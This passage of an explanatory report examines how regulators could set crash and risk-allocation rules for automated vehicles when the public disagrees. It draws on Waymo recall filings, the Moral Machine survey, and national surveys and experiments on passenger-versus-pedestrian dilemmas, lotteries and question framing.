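# Regulating moral tradeoffs in autonomous systems when the public disagrees

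## The choice regulators face when a vehicle cannot avoid harm

Governments that allow automated vehicles (cars, vans and trucks driven by software) on public roads must decide what the software may do when it cannot keep everyone safe. For example, a car's brakes might fail while it is carrying one passenger, with a pedestrian crossing ahead and a concrete barrier beside the lane. The car can either stay on course and hit the pedestrian or swerve into the barrier and possibly kill the passenger. Nobody has time to intervene, so the outcome depends on software that engineers finished months or years earlier.

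People disagree about what that software should do. Some would spare the pedestrian, who never agreed to take part in automated driving, while others would protect the passenger, who trusted the car enough to get in. A harm-allocation rule fixes who should bear harm or risk when a system cannot protect everyone. A regulator can impose one rule on every vehicle, let different places adopt different rules, or leave the choice to the people who own and ride in the cars.

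### From reflex to policy

Lawyers considered this problem long before automated vehicles existed. In 1915 the German jurist Josef Kohler imagined a driver who can no longer stop but can still steer, with people ahead, to the left and to the right. Kohler thought a court certainly could not punish the driver for whichever death followed. *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* (Kirchmair, 2023) recounts the case to show what has changed. Kohler was judging one person after the event, and a reaction in a fraction of a second is hardly a considered choice. The makers of an automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task under defined conditions, choose in advance and have time to deliberate. Kirchmair concludes that the choice must be made by law, because companies and private individuals have no right to make life-or-death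 decisions outside an emergency of their own. The premise is hard to dispute, but the conclusion is less secure, since a legislature could also deliberate in advance and decide to leave the choice to owners.

Vehicles running the same software release will also all behave in much the same way, whereas a reflex belongs to one driver. Recall filings with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, describe how robotaxis run by Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, drove into freeway construction zones in spring 2026. On 18 May alone, seven of them drove between cones into closed lanes around San Francisco Bay. The software had either failed to recognise the zones or given too high a priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo reported 3,871 affected vehicles and put the share with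 the defect at 100 percent. Between 16 and 29 June the company installed new software on all of them that, among other changes, gave construction zones a higher priority relative to other hazards.

None of this involved choosing between victims, but a harm-allocation rule in code would look roughly like a ranking of hazards. Waymo changed such a ranking across a fleet in two weeks, which no licensing authority could do with human drivers. Mistakes can spread across a fleet just as easily. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that after the June repair, Waymo vehicles had eleven more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November. The next recall appeared to cover the whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. The company wants 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026).

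### Rare dilemmas and everyday risk

The car with failed brakes is in a dilemma situation, where every available action harms someone and the system's action determines who is harmed. Writers on automated driving borrowed this kind of scenario from the trolley problem, a set of philosophical cases that began in 1967 with Philippa Foot's example of a runaway tram whose driver can only steer it towards five people or towards one.

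Such situations are rare. Goodall pointed out in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2016) that most drivers will never be in a fatal collision, let alone one that leaves time to reflect. A car that has lost its brakes may also have lost its steering, leaving it no choice to make. But Kirchmair expects that millions of cars will, between them, encounter even the most extraordinary case. Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane add in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies* (2021) that programmers will have to assign values to the things a car might hit, however rarely it hits them.

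Everyday risk distribution is the way ordinary choices of speed, distance and lane position constantly shift small risks between road users. Goodall takes an example from a 2014 patent, in which a car in the middle lane of a freeway has a large truck on its left and a small car on its right. A crash with the truck would presumably be worse, so the software keeps the vehicle a little closer to the small car. Over millions of miles, truck drivers would have slightly fewer crashes than the drivers of small cars, and neither group would have been consulted. Krügel and Uhl (2022), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, go further and argue that any manoeuvre in regular traffic redistributes risk. If they are right, regulators have no neutral setting to choose, because even driving exactly midway between two vehicles distributes risk.

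Much recent research has moved towards these ordinary cases. Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025) object in *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision* that trolley problems rarely apply to real driving, where the software has to balance safety, efficiency and traffic rules. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) treats driving ethics as considering the benefits and drawbacks of a vehicle's actions for all road users, including when the vehicle trades a little safety for a little speed.

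The difference matters to regulators because a rule for failed brakes might go unused for years, while a rule about following distances would apply on every trip. If a legislature writes only the rule for failed brakes, it leaves following distances to whoever programs the car.

### What a regulator can do

A uniform mandate is a law that requires every vehicle in a jurisdiction to follow the same rule for allocating harm. If the rule were to protect people outside the car, every car with failed brakes and a pedestrian ahead would swerve, regardless of its manufacturer or passengers. Everyone would know what to expect, but citizens who think the rule is wrong would still have to live under it.

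Regional variation means that harm-allocation rules differ between countries, states or cities. The same car might swerve on one side of a border and hold its course on the other. Programming this looks feasible. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) describes a planner that scores possible paths on several ethical criteria, including total risk, protection of the worst-off and equal treatment, and weights the scores according to regional guidelines. Deciding how large a region should be and how to treat visitors is harder than programming the rules.

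A user setting lets an owner or passenger choose how the vehicle allocates harm or risk. In the opening case, the passenger could have chosen that morning to be protected or sacrificed, but the pedestrian had no such control.

Regulators often choose neither a mandate nor a setting. They may instead forbid certain criteria without prescribing an outcome. Germany did this in 2021, when it barred vehicles from weighing personal characteristics, such as age, gender or physical and mental condition, in a choice between human lives. Such a ban rules out some reasons for swerving but doesn't determine whether the car should swerve. This matters in a case Goodall describes, where a car must hit one of two motorcyclists. Software that only minimised injury would always hit the one wearing a helmet.

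Regulators could also set no rule and leave the choice to manufacturers, who would probably favor passengers because passengers are their customers. Kirchmair cites a Mercedes representative who announced that the company's self-driving cars would put their occupants' safety ahead of that of others, such as pedestrians.

These options can be combined. A country could ban some criteria nationally, for instance, and permit a user setting within what remains.

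### What people are disagreeing about

When a survey finds the public split, some of the disagreement may come from people misunderstanding the situation. Krügel and Uhl showed a representative sample of Germans a picture of a self-driving car between two other road users and asked where it should drive. Participants had to first answer two questions about the situation correctly to finish the survey, and only 1,807 of 4,104 did. Without that check, the researchers would have counted thousands of misreadings as moral views. But excluding more than half the participants may have left a sample that no longer represents the country.

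Self-interest can look like moral disagreement too. Savulescu and colleagues cite an earlier survey in which 76 percent of participants wanted vehicles to save the most lives in a crash, although respondents also said they would rather buy one that protected its passengers. They largely agree about the rule but would like other people to follow it. The conflict may be milder when the danger is a small risk instead of certain death. In Krügel and Uhl's study, participants who imagined themselves inside the car positioned it much as neutral observers did, though it is easier to be generous when the danger is imaginary.

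The remaining moral disagreement is persistent, meaning that it continues after people have the facts and have heard each other's reasons. Disagreement among professional philosophers is fair evidence that it exists. Savulescu and colleagues note that in the standard trolley case utilitarians, who judge acts by their results, would divert the trolley from five people towards one. Some deontologists, who hold that certain acts are wrong even when they do more good, would refuse. A strict egalitarian should presumably toss a coin, so that all six people have the same chance of surviving.

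The remedy depends on the source. Information helps with ignorance, and a binding rule helps with self-interest because it stops each buyer from free-riding on everyone else's restraint. Neither does much for persistent disagreement, where the regulator needs a defensible way to choose between views that informed people hold in good faith. Savulescu and colleagues argue that public attitudes should carry much more weight here than on questions where ethicists agree. But no majority would justify software that favoured its own ethnic group.

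### Tests for a rule, and the evidence for them

The obvious test of any option is safety, measured by the total number of people it leaves dead or injured. That total has to include people hurt because a badly chosen rule delayed a technology that would have protected them.

Regulators need a separate test of fairness to people outside the vehicle, since pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers bear risk from a machine they didn't buy and aren't riding in. Total harm can be low even when it falls unevenly. Goodall warns that a car programmed to leave extra room behind heavy vehicles, which do more damage in a crash, could have a larger share of its collisions with small, cheap cars. If the owners of those cars are mostly poor, the effect is close to discrimination.

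Legitimacy concerns how a rule is made. Savulescu and colleagues hold that in a democracy a law can be legitimate without public support, as long as the public had a part in making it, for example by electing the people who did. A properly enacted law can still lack public acceptance, in that people may refuse to buy the vehicles, ride in them or tolerate them on their street. Respondents in the survey with the 76 percent majority said they would be less likely to buy a self-driving car if the government required it to save the most lives. If they meant it, a mandate that saved lives in each crash could increase deaths overall by keeping people in ordinary cars.

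Regulators also have to consider enforceability, meaning whether an official can tell if a vehicle complies. Many countries rely on type approval, official certification that a vehicle model meets legal requirements before it may be sold. This works well for anything inspectors can measure. British law and the new UN rules also compare the vehicle with a careful and competent human driver. That standard is some help in judging following distances, but much less in judging a response to failed brakes, where a human would act on reflex. Software design also affects how easily officials can check compliance. In Goodall's preferred approach, the vehicle calculates explicit risks, so investigators can retrace its calculations after a crash. They would find it harder to explain behaviour that a system had learned from examples.

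No single kind of evidence covers all five tests. Surveys record what people prefer and where they disagree, and the Moral Machine study did this with millions of online participants. But Savulescu and colleagues caution that mood and wording can sway the answers, and popularity does not make a preference just. Experiments better explain why answers change, because researchers can vary one feature at a time, such as whether the respondent is in the car, but the choices are usually still hypothetical.

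Deliberation comes closest to showing which disagreements stem from ignorance and which persist once people are informed. In a deliberative poll, researchers survey a random sample of citizens before and after they receive a balanced briefing, discuss the issue in small groups and question experts. The researchers learn what citizens would think if informed, which may differ from what voters think now. Theorists can work out which rules follow from which principles, and whether people with different principles could accept the same rule, but they cannot establish which principles the public holds.

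Legal texts set out what manufacturers must and must not do, and leave them free to decide the rest. Crash records, recall filings and observed driving provide evidence of whether vehicles comply. These data can also reveal shifts in risk that no engineer intended. They are least useful for the case that started the debate, because they very rarely include a car with failed brakes, working steering and a choice between two people.

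## What surveys show about disagreement over crash decisions

The largest attempt to record what the public wants in dilemmas is the Moral Machine, a website that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology opened in June 2016. By December 2017, about 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories had made 39.6 million decisions on the site. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) reported the results in *The Moral Machine experiment*.

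### How the Moral Machine measured preferences

The researchers built an online game and relied on it spreading, rather than drawing a sample from any population. After a session of 13 dilemmas, visitors received a summary comparing their choices with everyone else's, which they could share with their social network. The site eventually ran in ten languages.

In each dilemma, the car could stay on course or swerve, and either choice killed one group of one to five characters and spared another. The researchers varied nine attributes. Six described the characters: species (human or pet), number, age, gender, fitness and social status. The other three described the scene: whether the car had to swerve to spare a group, whether the group was in the car or on the road, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. Software assembled 12 of the 13 dilemmas from about 26 million possible combinations,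 so hardly anyone saw the same one twice.

Awad and colleagues used conjoint analysis, a survey method that varies many features at random to estimate the effect of each separately. They measured the average marginal component effect, which is the probability that visitors spare a group with some attribute minus the probability that they spare a group with the opposite attribute, averaged over everything else in the scene.

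Suppose a hundred visitors each judge one dilemma between a child and an elderly person. If the car doesn't swerve, it will hit the child in fifty dilemmas and the elderly person in the other fifty. Visitors spare the child 35 times in the first fifty and 40 times in the second. The child survives in 75 cases and the elderly person in 25, so the effect of being young is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.50.

The same hundred answers also show the effect of staying on course. Visitors kept the car in its lane 15 times in the first fifty answers and 40 times in the second fifty, or 55 times in all, so the effect is 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10. Some of these visitors were reluctant to swerve, but this doesn't distort the age figure, because the child and the elderly person were in the car's path equally often.

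An effect of 0.50 thus means that about three in four choices went the same way. The table lists the worldwide effects as given in *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences* (Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair, 2024) and the rough split each implies in a direct choice between the two alternatives.

| Preference | Average effect | Approximate split of choices |
|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 0.58 | 79 to 21 |
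| More lives over fewer | 0.51 | 76 to 24 |
| Young over elderly | 0.49 | 75 to 25 |
| Lawful over unlawful pedestrians | 0.35 | 68 to 32 |
| Higher over lower social status | 0.35 | 68 to 32 |
| Fit over unfit | 0.16 | 58 to 42 |
| Women over men | 0.12 | 56 to 44 |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0.10 | 55 to 45 |
| Staying on course over swerving | 0.06 | 53 to 47 |

Visitors were most likely to spare a baby in a stroller, a girl, a boy and a pregnant woman. They spared criminals less often than dogs but more often than cats. The strong preference for the young conflicts with Germany's ban on weighing personal characteristics.

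Nearly half a million visitors also answered questions about their age, education, gender, income, politics and religion. None of these characteristics made much difference to their choices, and none divided visitors into groups with opposite preferences. Men and women both tended to spare women, although women did so more strongly. The quarter of choices that favoured the elderly must have come from every part of the sample, so a regulator could not satisfy the dissenters by consulting one age group or one political party.

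### Differences between countries

Awad and colleagues found larger differences between countries. For the 130 countries with at least a hundred respondents, they rescaled each of the nine effects to show how far a country lay above or below the others. An algorithm then grouped countries with similar profiles into three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and many European countries. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster consists of Latin America, France and several places with a history of French influence.

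The preferences for sparing the young and people of higher social status were weakest in the Eastern cluster and strongest in the Southern one. Southern countries also had a stronger preference for sparing women and fit people, and a weaker preference for sparing humans over pets. The preferences for sparing pedestrians over passengers and the lawful over the unlawful varied little across the three clusters.

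The researchers then compared these preferences with other national characteristics. Visitors from individualistic cultures had a stronger preference for saving the larger group, while those from collectivistic cultures, which stress respect for older people, had a weaker preference for saving the young. In richer countries with stronger legal institutions, visitors were less willing to spare pedestrians who crossed illegally. Visitors from countries with greater income inequality treated rich and poor characters more unequally, and the preference for sparing women was stronger where women's health and survival were better. The correlations range from about 0.3 to 0.5, where 1 would mean that two rankings of countries matched perfectly, so many countries depart from each pattern. The researchers did not try to establish causes.

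Rescaled scores show only how a country compares with others, so they do not establish that the three clusters hold incompatible moralities. A country can rank last on a preference that most of its people hold. On saving more lives, the national effects that the researchers plotted against individualism range from roughly 0.4 to 0.6. At 0.4, about 70 percent of choices favour the larger group, and at 0.6 about 80 percent do. Regulators who followed the majority would therefore write the same rule in countries at either end of that range.

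The strength of a preference matters when it conflicts with another. If a car must hit either one child or two elderly people, the preference for the young favours the child and the preference for saving more lives favours the elderly pair. A country with a strong preference for the young might spare the child, while one with a weaker preference might spare the pair, even though majorities in both favour children and favour saving more lives. The case for different national rules would be strongest in such conflicts. For gender, even the direction of the preference is not universal. Awad and colleagues found a preference for women in nearly all countries but not every one.

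### What the Moral Machine left out

Respondents to Awad and colleagues' online survey were self-selected. Among those who gave their details, 27 percent were women, and most users had been to college and were in their twenties or thirties. To check how much this mattered, Awad and colleagues reweighted their American respondents to match US census data on age, gender, income and education. Every effect kept its direction and rank except the preference for sparing pedestrians over passengers. That preference is central for a regulator because it applies when a car's brakes fail with a pedestrian ahead.

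Everyone in the sample had sought out a game about self-driving cars, and reweighting cannot correct for that. The researchers reply that their clusters resemble cultural maps drawn from other surveys, which would be unlikely if the answers were noise. This is a good defence of the comparisons between countries, but it does less to support the absolute figures, because young male graduates could differ from the general public in the same way everywhere and still differ from country to country.

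Visitors also had to choose one group or the other. They could not answer that they were unsure or that the car should ignore the differences between the groups. *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (Bigman and Gray, 2020) found that many people choose equal treatment when they can. The scenarios also left out uncertainty, since the car could always tell a child from an adult and whoever it hit always died.

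### Minorities behind a national average

An average effect does not show how choices are spread across people. If 75 percent of choices spare the child, three-quarters of visitors might always spare the child while the rest never do, which would be a deep moral division. Or everyone might spare the child three times out of four, depending on who else is in the scene, which would be broad agreement on a complicated rule.

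For *Should it stay, or swerve?* (2024), Habla, Kataria and colleagues invited 2,500 members of a University of Gothenburg survey panel, balanced by sex, age and education to resemble the Swedish population. The survey ran in spring 2017, and 1,317 of those invited answered at least one question, making 12,815 decisions between them.

Respondents read that a rock had fallen in front of a self-driving car. If the car continued, it would hit the rock and everyone inside would die. If it swerved left, it would kill everyone on a pedestrian crossing in the other lane. Each respondent saw ten combinations of one to five passengers and one to five pedestrians, and decided how the car should be programmed for each. The researchers wanted to exclude the self-interest that had appeared in 2016 surveys about which car people would buy, so they told respondents to answer as impartial spectators.

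The researchers randomly assigned respondents to one of three versions, in which the pedestrians were adults crossing lawfully, adults crossing on a red light, or ten-year-old children crossing lawfully.

| Pedestrians | Choices that killed the passengers | People who always killed the passengers | People who always killed the pedestrians | People who always saved the larger group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
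| Adults crossing lawfully | 78% | 53% | 8% | 24% |
| Adults crossing on red | 61% | 36% | 22% | 23% |
| Children crossing lawfully | 89% | 66% | 3% | 13% |

When the adults crossed on red, 61 percent of choices still sacrificed the passengers, but only about a third of respondents always protected the jaywalkers. More than a fifth always sacrificed them, and nearly a quarter considered only the number of people at risk. A law based on the 61 percent figure would have overruled these last two groups, who disagreed with it for different reasons.

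The figures on saving lives are just as easy to misread. In the version with adults crossing lawfully, 67 percent of choices saved the larger group when the groups differed in size, but only 24 percent of people saved the larger group every time. Many of the rest always protected pedestrians, and their choices counted as saving more lives whenever pedestrians were the larger group.

Habla and colleagues also estimated how many passengers a car would have to hold before the average respondent would sacrifice a pedestrian to save them. For one adult crossing lawfully, the number was about four, and adding a second pedestrian would reverse the decision. For one jaywalker, the choice was evenly balanced at two passengers. For one child, the number was six, which the researchers extrapolated because no respondent saw a car with more than five passengers. The researchers connect these results to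 threshold deontology, the view that some acts are wrong unless enough lives depend on them. However, this view may describe few Swedes. More than half the respondents in the first version never sacrificed the pedestrians, so the threshold of four is partly an average of them and people who would sacrifice pedestrians if the car held just one more person.

The design also could not separate a preference for sparing pedestrians from a dislike of swerving into people, because the car always spared the pedestrians by staying on course. The Moral Machine varied the two separately and found only slight preferences for sparing pedestrians and for staying on course. Some of the 78 percent may therefore reflect reluctance to swerve.

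### Small risks instead of certain deaths

In Krügel and Uhl's German survey, the 1,807 participants who passed the comprehension check could place a self-driving car at any of 99 positions between two neighbouring vehicles. The chance of a collision was very small. It was lowest in the middle and rose ever more steeply as the car approached either side. Any collision would kill everyone involved. Each participant judged one situation, with between one and five people in the neighbouring vehicles.

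A participant who wanted only to avoid crashes would have left the car in the middle. When the vehicles on both sides held one person each, the average position was almost exactly there. When the numbers differed, participants on average moved the car towards the vehicle with fewer people in it, accepting a slightly higher chance of a crash in return for fewer deaths if one happened.

The distance from the fuller vehicle grew modestly, by about two positions for each step in the ratio of passengers, or eight or nine positions out of 99 when one side had five people and the other had one. Participants also gave a cyclist a little more room than a car with a single occupant. Krügel and Uhl suggest that cyclists may have earned the extra room by putting others at less risk. Cyclists' greater fragility does not explain it, since every collision was fatal for both parties.

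The paper reports average positions but not how many participants chose each one, so it is hard to tell how divided Germans were. An average near the middle could come from general agreement or from two opposed camps. Even a wide spread would not prove moral disagreement, because some apparent disagreement about risk may come from imprecise use of the slider. In a follow-up, the researchers asked 51 participants to find the position with the lowest chance of a crash, a question with a correct answer. The average was almost exactly right, but the reported standard error implies that individual answers typically missed by about twelve positions, more than the whole shift between one passenger and five.

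The study suggests that people care about the number of people at risk when judging lane position, as they do when judging crashes. A regulator could not use this finding to set an exact following distance.

### Leaving the decision to chance

In *Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), Rafiee objects that the Moral Machine invited people to discriminate by age, gender and status and ignored the legal position of those involved. Australian researchers used a questionnaire that dropped these comparisons and described the legal implications of each crash. It also let respondents have the car pick an outcome at random, through what the researchers called an Objective Decision System.

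*People's Perception and Expectation of Moral Settings in Autonomous Vehicles*, by Rafiee, Breakey and colleagues, reports an online survey of 516 adults conducted between August and October 2021, with recruitment targets for each age group. Respondents chose the random option most often in five of the six scenarios.

In one scenario, a car with failed brakes could go over a cliff with its passenger or swerve into a bystander. About 55 percent of respondents left the outcome to chance. Two-thirds of the 233 who made a choice would sacrifice the passenger, but they made up only 30 percent of the whole sample. In another scenario, the car could hit one cyclist or continue towards five people who were crossing illegally. More than half of respondents left the outcome to chance, and 58 percent of the others would continue towards the five.

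Respondents were more willing to choose an outcome when they could prevent a death. In one scenario, a pallet fell from a truck, and the car could kill its passenger, kill a motorcyclist without a helmet or severely injure one with a helmet. About 42 percent of the sample chose to injure the rider with the helmet, while 37 percent preferred to leave the outcome to chance. Injuring the rider with the helmet is also the outcome in Goodall's helmet example. This was the only scenario in which a specific choice was the most common answer.

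Respondents who chose between saving five passengers and five pedestrians crossing lawfully showed no significant majority for either group. The same was true for three passengers and one lawful pedestrian. In the second case, 58 percent of the sample preferred to leave the outcome to chance, although a 50-50 draw would kill the three passengers half the time.

Rafiee concludes from these answers that Australians put lawful behaviour ahead of saving the greater number, but the figures offer limited support for this. In the scenario with the cyclist, only about 27 percent of all respondents chose to endanger the five people who were breaking the law. Under Rafiee's proposed policy, a car would also drive its three passengers into a tree to save one lawful pedestrian, but respondents who made a choice in that scenario split almost evenly.

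Some respondents may have favored a lottery because they believed everyone deserves the same odds, others because they did not want to choose a victim. Calling the lottery an objective system probably also made it more attractive. In the cliff scenario, 62 percent of people with a high-school education chose it, compared with 40 percent of those with a postgraduate degree. Rafiee and colleagues suggest that the postgraduate group may have been more confident in their own views.

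### Shared and contested preferences

Saving more people rather than fewer has the broadest support. This preference appears in the Moral Machine across cultures, in two-thirds of the Swedish choices involving lawful adults, and in how Germans positioned a car between two others. Support for it as a strict rule is weaker, since most Swedes set it aside at least once and most Australians preferred chance when the choice was three against one. Preferring humans to pets had even stronger support in the Moral Machine, but regulators are unlikely to need survey evidence on that question. Support for sparing children was strong in the worldwide and Swedish results, though it varied more between clusters.

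People also tend to give less protection to pedestrians who break the law, but they disagree on how much less. In Sweden, the share of choices that spared the pedestrians fell from 78 to 61 percent when they crossed against a red light. Most choices still protected them, so a rule that sacrificed jaywalkers would go further than most respondents did.

The choice between passengers and people outside the car is much more contested. Pew Research Center's 2022 survey report *Americans cautious about the deployment of driverless cars* found that 40 percent of US adults thought a car in an unavoidable accident should put its passengers first, 18 percent would put people outside first, and 41 percent were unsure. Excluding the unsure respondents would have produced a 69 percent majority for passengers, even though the largest group had no settled view for a regulator to follow.

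Five years earlier, New Yorkers had seemed to want the opposite. Streetsblog NYC's *New Yorkers Want Driverless Cars to Prioritize Pedestrian Safety* (2017) reports a poll of 880 likely voters in the city, 80 percent of whom said that a car should swerve to avoid a pedestrian. The advocacy group Transportation Alternatives commissioned the poll. Car owners made up a larger share of the sample than of the city, but that is unlikely to explain the result. The wording of the question probably explains more. The pollsters told respondents that swerving might injure the occupant, whereas continuing would certainly hit the pedestrian. Pew asked only whose safety should come first. A person could consistently give both answers if they accepted some risk of injury to a passenger but not a passenger's death.

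### Who should set the rule

Americans also disagree about who should set standards for how driverless vehicles are used. When Pew Research Center asked who should have a major role, 62 percent said the companies that develop the vehicles, 54 percent said the people who use them, and 53 percent said the federal government. Respondents could give a major role to more than one group. Among Democrats and people who lean Democratic, 66 percent wanted a major federal role, compared with 38 percent of Republicans and people who lean Republican. A fifth of Republicans wanted no federal role.

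These answers concern standards in general, and people may feel differently about a rule on who dies. Robohub's *If a death by an autonomous car is unavoidable, who should die?* describes an early poll that asked readers of the robotics website who should make that decision. Forty-four percent chose the passenger, 33 percent chose lawmakers, and only 12 percent chose manufacturers or designers. Robotics enthusiasts who answer an online poll do not represent the public. Still, compared with Pew's 62 percent, the low figure for manufacturers suggests that people may trust companies to set technical standards but not want them to decide who dies.

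YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2026) reports a May survey of 1,112 US adult citizens in which 71 percent wanted more regulation of driverless cars and 6 percent wanted less. Among people aged 65 and over, 73 percent wanted much more regulation, compared with 30 percent of those under 30. Only 4 percent of respondents had ever ridden in a driverless car. The published questions do not cover who should set a crash rule, and someone who wants stricter testing may still want to choose how their own car behaves in a crash.

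## Experiments on what changes people's answers

Two polls on the same kind of crash can produce opposite majorities, as the national and New York surveys did on passengers and pedestrians. Experimenters can measure how much of the difference comes from the question by giving different versions of it to randomly chosen groups. These groups should have similar moral views on average, so a large difference in their answers probably comes from the wording, the picture or the role the researchers gave them.

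### Passengers, pedestrians and observers

In *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas*, Mayer, Bell and Buchner (2021) randomly assigned people to imagine themselves as a passenger, a pedestrian or an observer. Participants saw sketches of a self-driving car that could not stop in time. They had 15 seconds to decide whether it should hit an obstacle and kill whoever was inside, or hit whoever was on the road.

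The Düsseldorf psychologists ran four versions of the experiment. In the first two, one passenger faced one, two, five or ten pedestrians, and in the other two, one pedestrian faced one to ten passengers. The psychologists tested each design on a mostly student sample (325 and 312 people) and then on an older online panel (365 and 388 people).

In all four experiments, people in the pedestrian role were the most willing to sacrifice the passengers, and people in the passenger role the least. The size of the difference, measured by a statistic called *w*, was between 0.22 and 0.26, where 0.1 counts as small and 0.3 as medium. Still, most people in the passenger role would sacrifice the passenger to save a group of pedestrians, and most in the pedestrian role would sacrifice the pedestrian to save several passengers.

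Observers seem to have sided mainly with the larger group. They did not consistently favor passengers or pedestrians. When the pedestrians could outnumber the passenger, observers answered more like people in the pedestrian role. When the passengers could outnumber the pedestrian, observers in the panel answered almost exactly like people in the passenger role, while student observers answered about midway between the two roles.

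The effect of role was smaller among 609 Americans who chose between sacrificing one passenger and one pedestrian. This was the first of seven studies, conducted in the United States and Denmark, in *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles* (Frank, Chrysochou and colleagues, 2019). Of the people who imagined themselves as the passenger, 32.4 percent would kill the pedestrian, compared with 22.8 percent of those who imagined themselves as the pedestrian and 30.7 percent of observers. About two-thirds of the people in the passenger role therefore chose to sacrifice the passenger.

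Frank and colleagues report most of their effects as odds ratios. Odds of 32.4 to 67.6 are about 1.6 times as high as odds of 22.8 to 77.2, and the ratio was 1.64 after adjustment for age, gender and driving habits. In their last study, 128 people in a Danish laboratory took each role in turn and judged 28 dilemmas in each. The odds of sacrificing the pedestrians were 2.87 times as high in the passenger role as in the pedestrian role. The design may partly explain this larger effect, because participants who change roles can guess that the researchers expect their answers to change too.

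People might also choose self-sacrifice because it looks good. Mayer and colleagues tested this with another 1,380 adults, who imagined being a pedestrian in the path of a car with five passengers. In a group asked directly, 41.0 percent agreed that the car should sacrifice the passengers to save the respondent.

The other participants saw the same statement beside a second one, such as "I was born in November or December". They reported only whether they agreed with both or neither, or with exactly one. Nobody could infer an individual's view, but the researchers could estimate the group's, because about 15.8 percent of Germans are born in those two months. If 40 percent of the group wanted the car to save them, about 57 percent should answer "both or neither" (0.40 × 0.158 + 0.60 × 0.842 ≈ 0.57). Working backwards from the actual answers, the researchers estimated that 40.1 percent wanted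 the car to save them, almost the same as the direct figure.

The method can detect flattering answers. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, it reduced the share of people who said they washed their hands properly from 94.5 to 78.1 percent. So participants probably told the Düsseldorf researchers what they believed, though they may have been wrong about how they would feel in a real crash. The 41 percent were not necessarily selfish, since some may have thought that a car should never kill a bystander to save its passengers. The experiment had no observer group, so it could not separate the two motives.

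### Small changes to the scene

Some of the concern for pedestrians in the Swedish survey may have reflected a dislike of swerving. Frank and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the car's default path, which led to the pedestrian in their first study and to a barrier that would kill the passenger in their second. About a quarter of participants sacrificed the pedestrian in both studies. Reluctance to swerve therefore explains little of the preference for pedestrians, at least among these American participants.

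Moving the passenger from the front left seat to the back had a much larger effect, although the seat has no obvious moral importance. Frank and colleagues tested this in a study of 302 people. The picture showed no steering wheel, and the instructions said that the car drove itself. With the passenger in the back, the share of people who would kill the pedestrian rose from 18.4 to 44.9 percent among those in the passenger role and from 15.7 to 30.0 percent among those in the pedestrian role. It barely changed among observers. Each group had only about fifty people, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but across all groups the odds of choosing to kill the pedestrian more than doubled.

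Frank and colleagues suggest that people hold someone in the driver's seat partly responsible, even when that person has no control over the car. If so, the public could look more willing to sacrifice passengers in a survey illustrated with a privately owned car than in one illustrated with a robotaxi and a customer in the back.

A confusing picture can reverse a result. In one of the online studies, participants were less willing to sacrifice a pedestrian who crossed on red than one who crossed lawfully. The researchers then noticed that the red light could have been meant for the car. For the Danish experiment, they drew separate lights for the car and the pedestrian, and there crossing on red multiplied the pedestrian's odds of being sacrificed by 3.63.

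### An option to treat people equally

Bigman and Gray let participants choose equal treatment. They argued that the Moral Machine's forced choices made the public appear to want cars to discriminate. According to Cosmos' *How morally egalitarian are we?*, they also argued that the Moral Machine's results contradict a well-documented preference for equal treatment, which the US Constitution and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights also express.

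The Moral Machine researchers replied that the wording had made the equality option attractive. Bigman and Gray had already used a less favourable wording in their second study, and the share choosing equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half the questions. The Moral Machine team also had an unpublished test that avoided the loaded language. After 13 dilemmas, visitors could choose to set a slider for each of the nine attributes. However, they may have tried to keep their slider settings consistent with the forced choices they had just made.

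The two sets of results conflict less than the dispute suggests. People who don't care about gender should spare men and women about equally often, so their choices cancel out. The Moral Machine's effect of 0.12 for gender could therefore come from 12 percent of visitors who always spare women and 88 percent who are indifferent. The effect for age was 0.49, so as many as half the visitors could be indifferent to age. Regulators need to know both the average preference, which forced choices measure, and how many people want the car to ignore the attribute, which an equality option measures. A small average preference is a poor reason to overrule a large group that wants the attribute ignored.

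Paulo and Bigman argue that equal treatment is also ambiguous and propose the concept of impartiality instead. Suppose a car must hit either one man or two women. Software that ignores gender could save the larger group, toss a coin or stay on course. All three policies treat men and women alike, but they can result in different people being killed. People who agree on equal treatment therefore agree on what the car must ignore, but they could still disagree about what it should do.

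In *Autonomous systems in ethical dilemmas*, Bodenschatz, Uhl and Walkowitz (2021) avoided this ambiguity by describing a lottery explicitly. They asked Americans about an empty self-driving car that could kill one pedestrian, kill two, or let a random draw with equal odds decide. Of the 389 participants who passed the attention checks, 67.6 percent would save the two and 30.6 percent chose the draw.

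The draw was more popular when no outcome was clearly better. Another 372 Americans considered software that could send the only available specialist to one of two COVID-19 patients, a 50-year-old with a 75 percent chance of survival or a 59-year-old with an 85 percent chance. Of these respondents, 51.1 percent chose the draw, 32.0 percent chose to save the older patient and 16.9 percent chose to save the younger one.

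Leaving the decision to chance was much more popular in the Australian survey, even with three lives at stake against one. The survey's flattering name for this option may not explain the whole gap, because the countries and scenarios also differed. Still, the plain description probably gives a better estimate of how many people want a car to choose at random.

### Choosing without knowing who one will be

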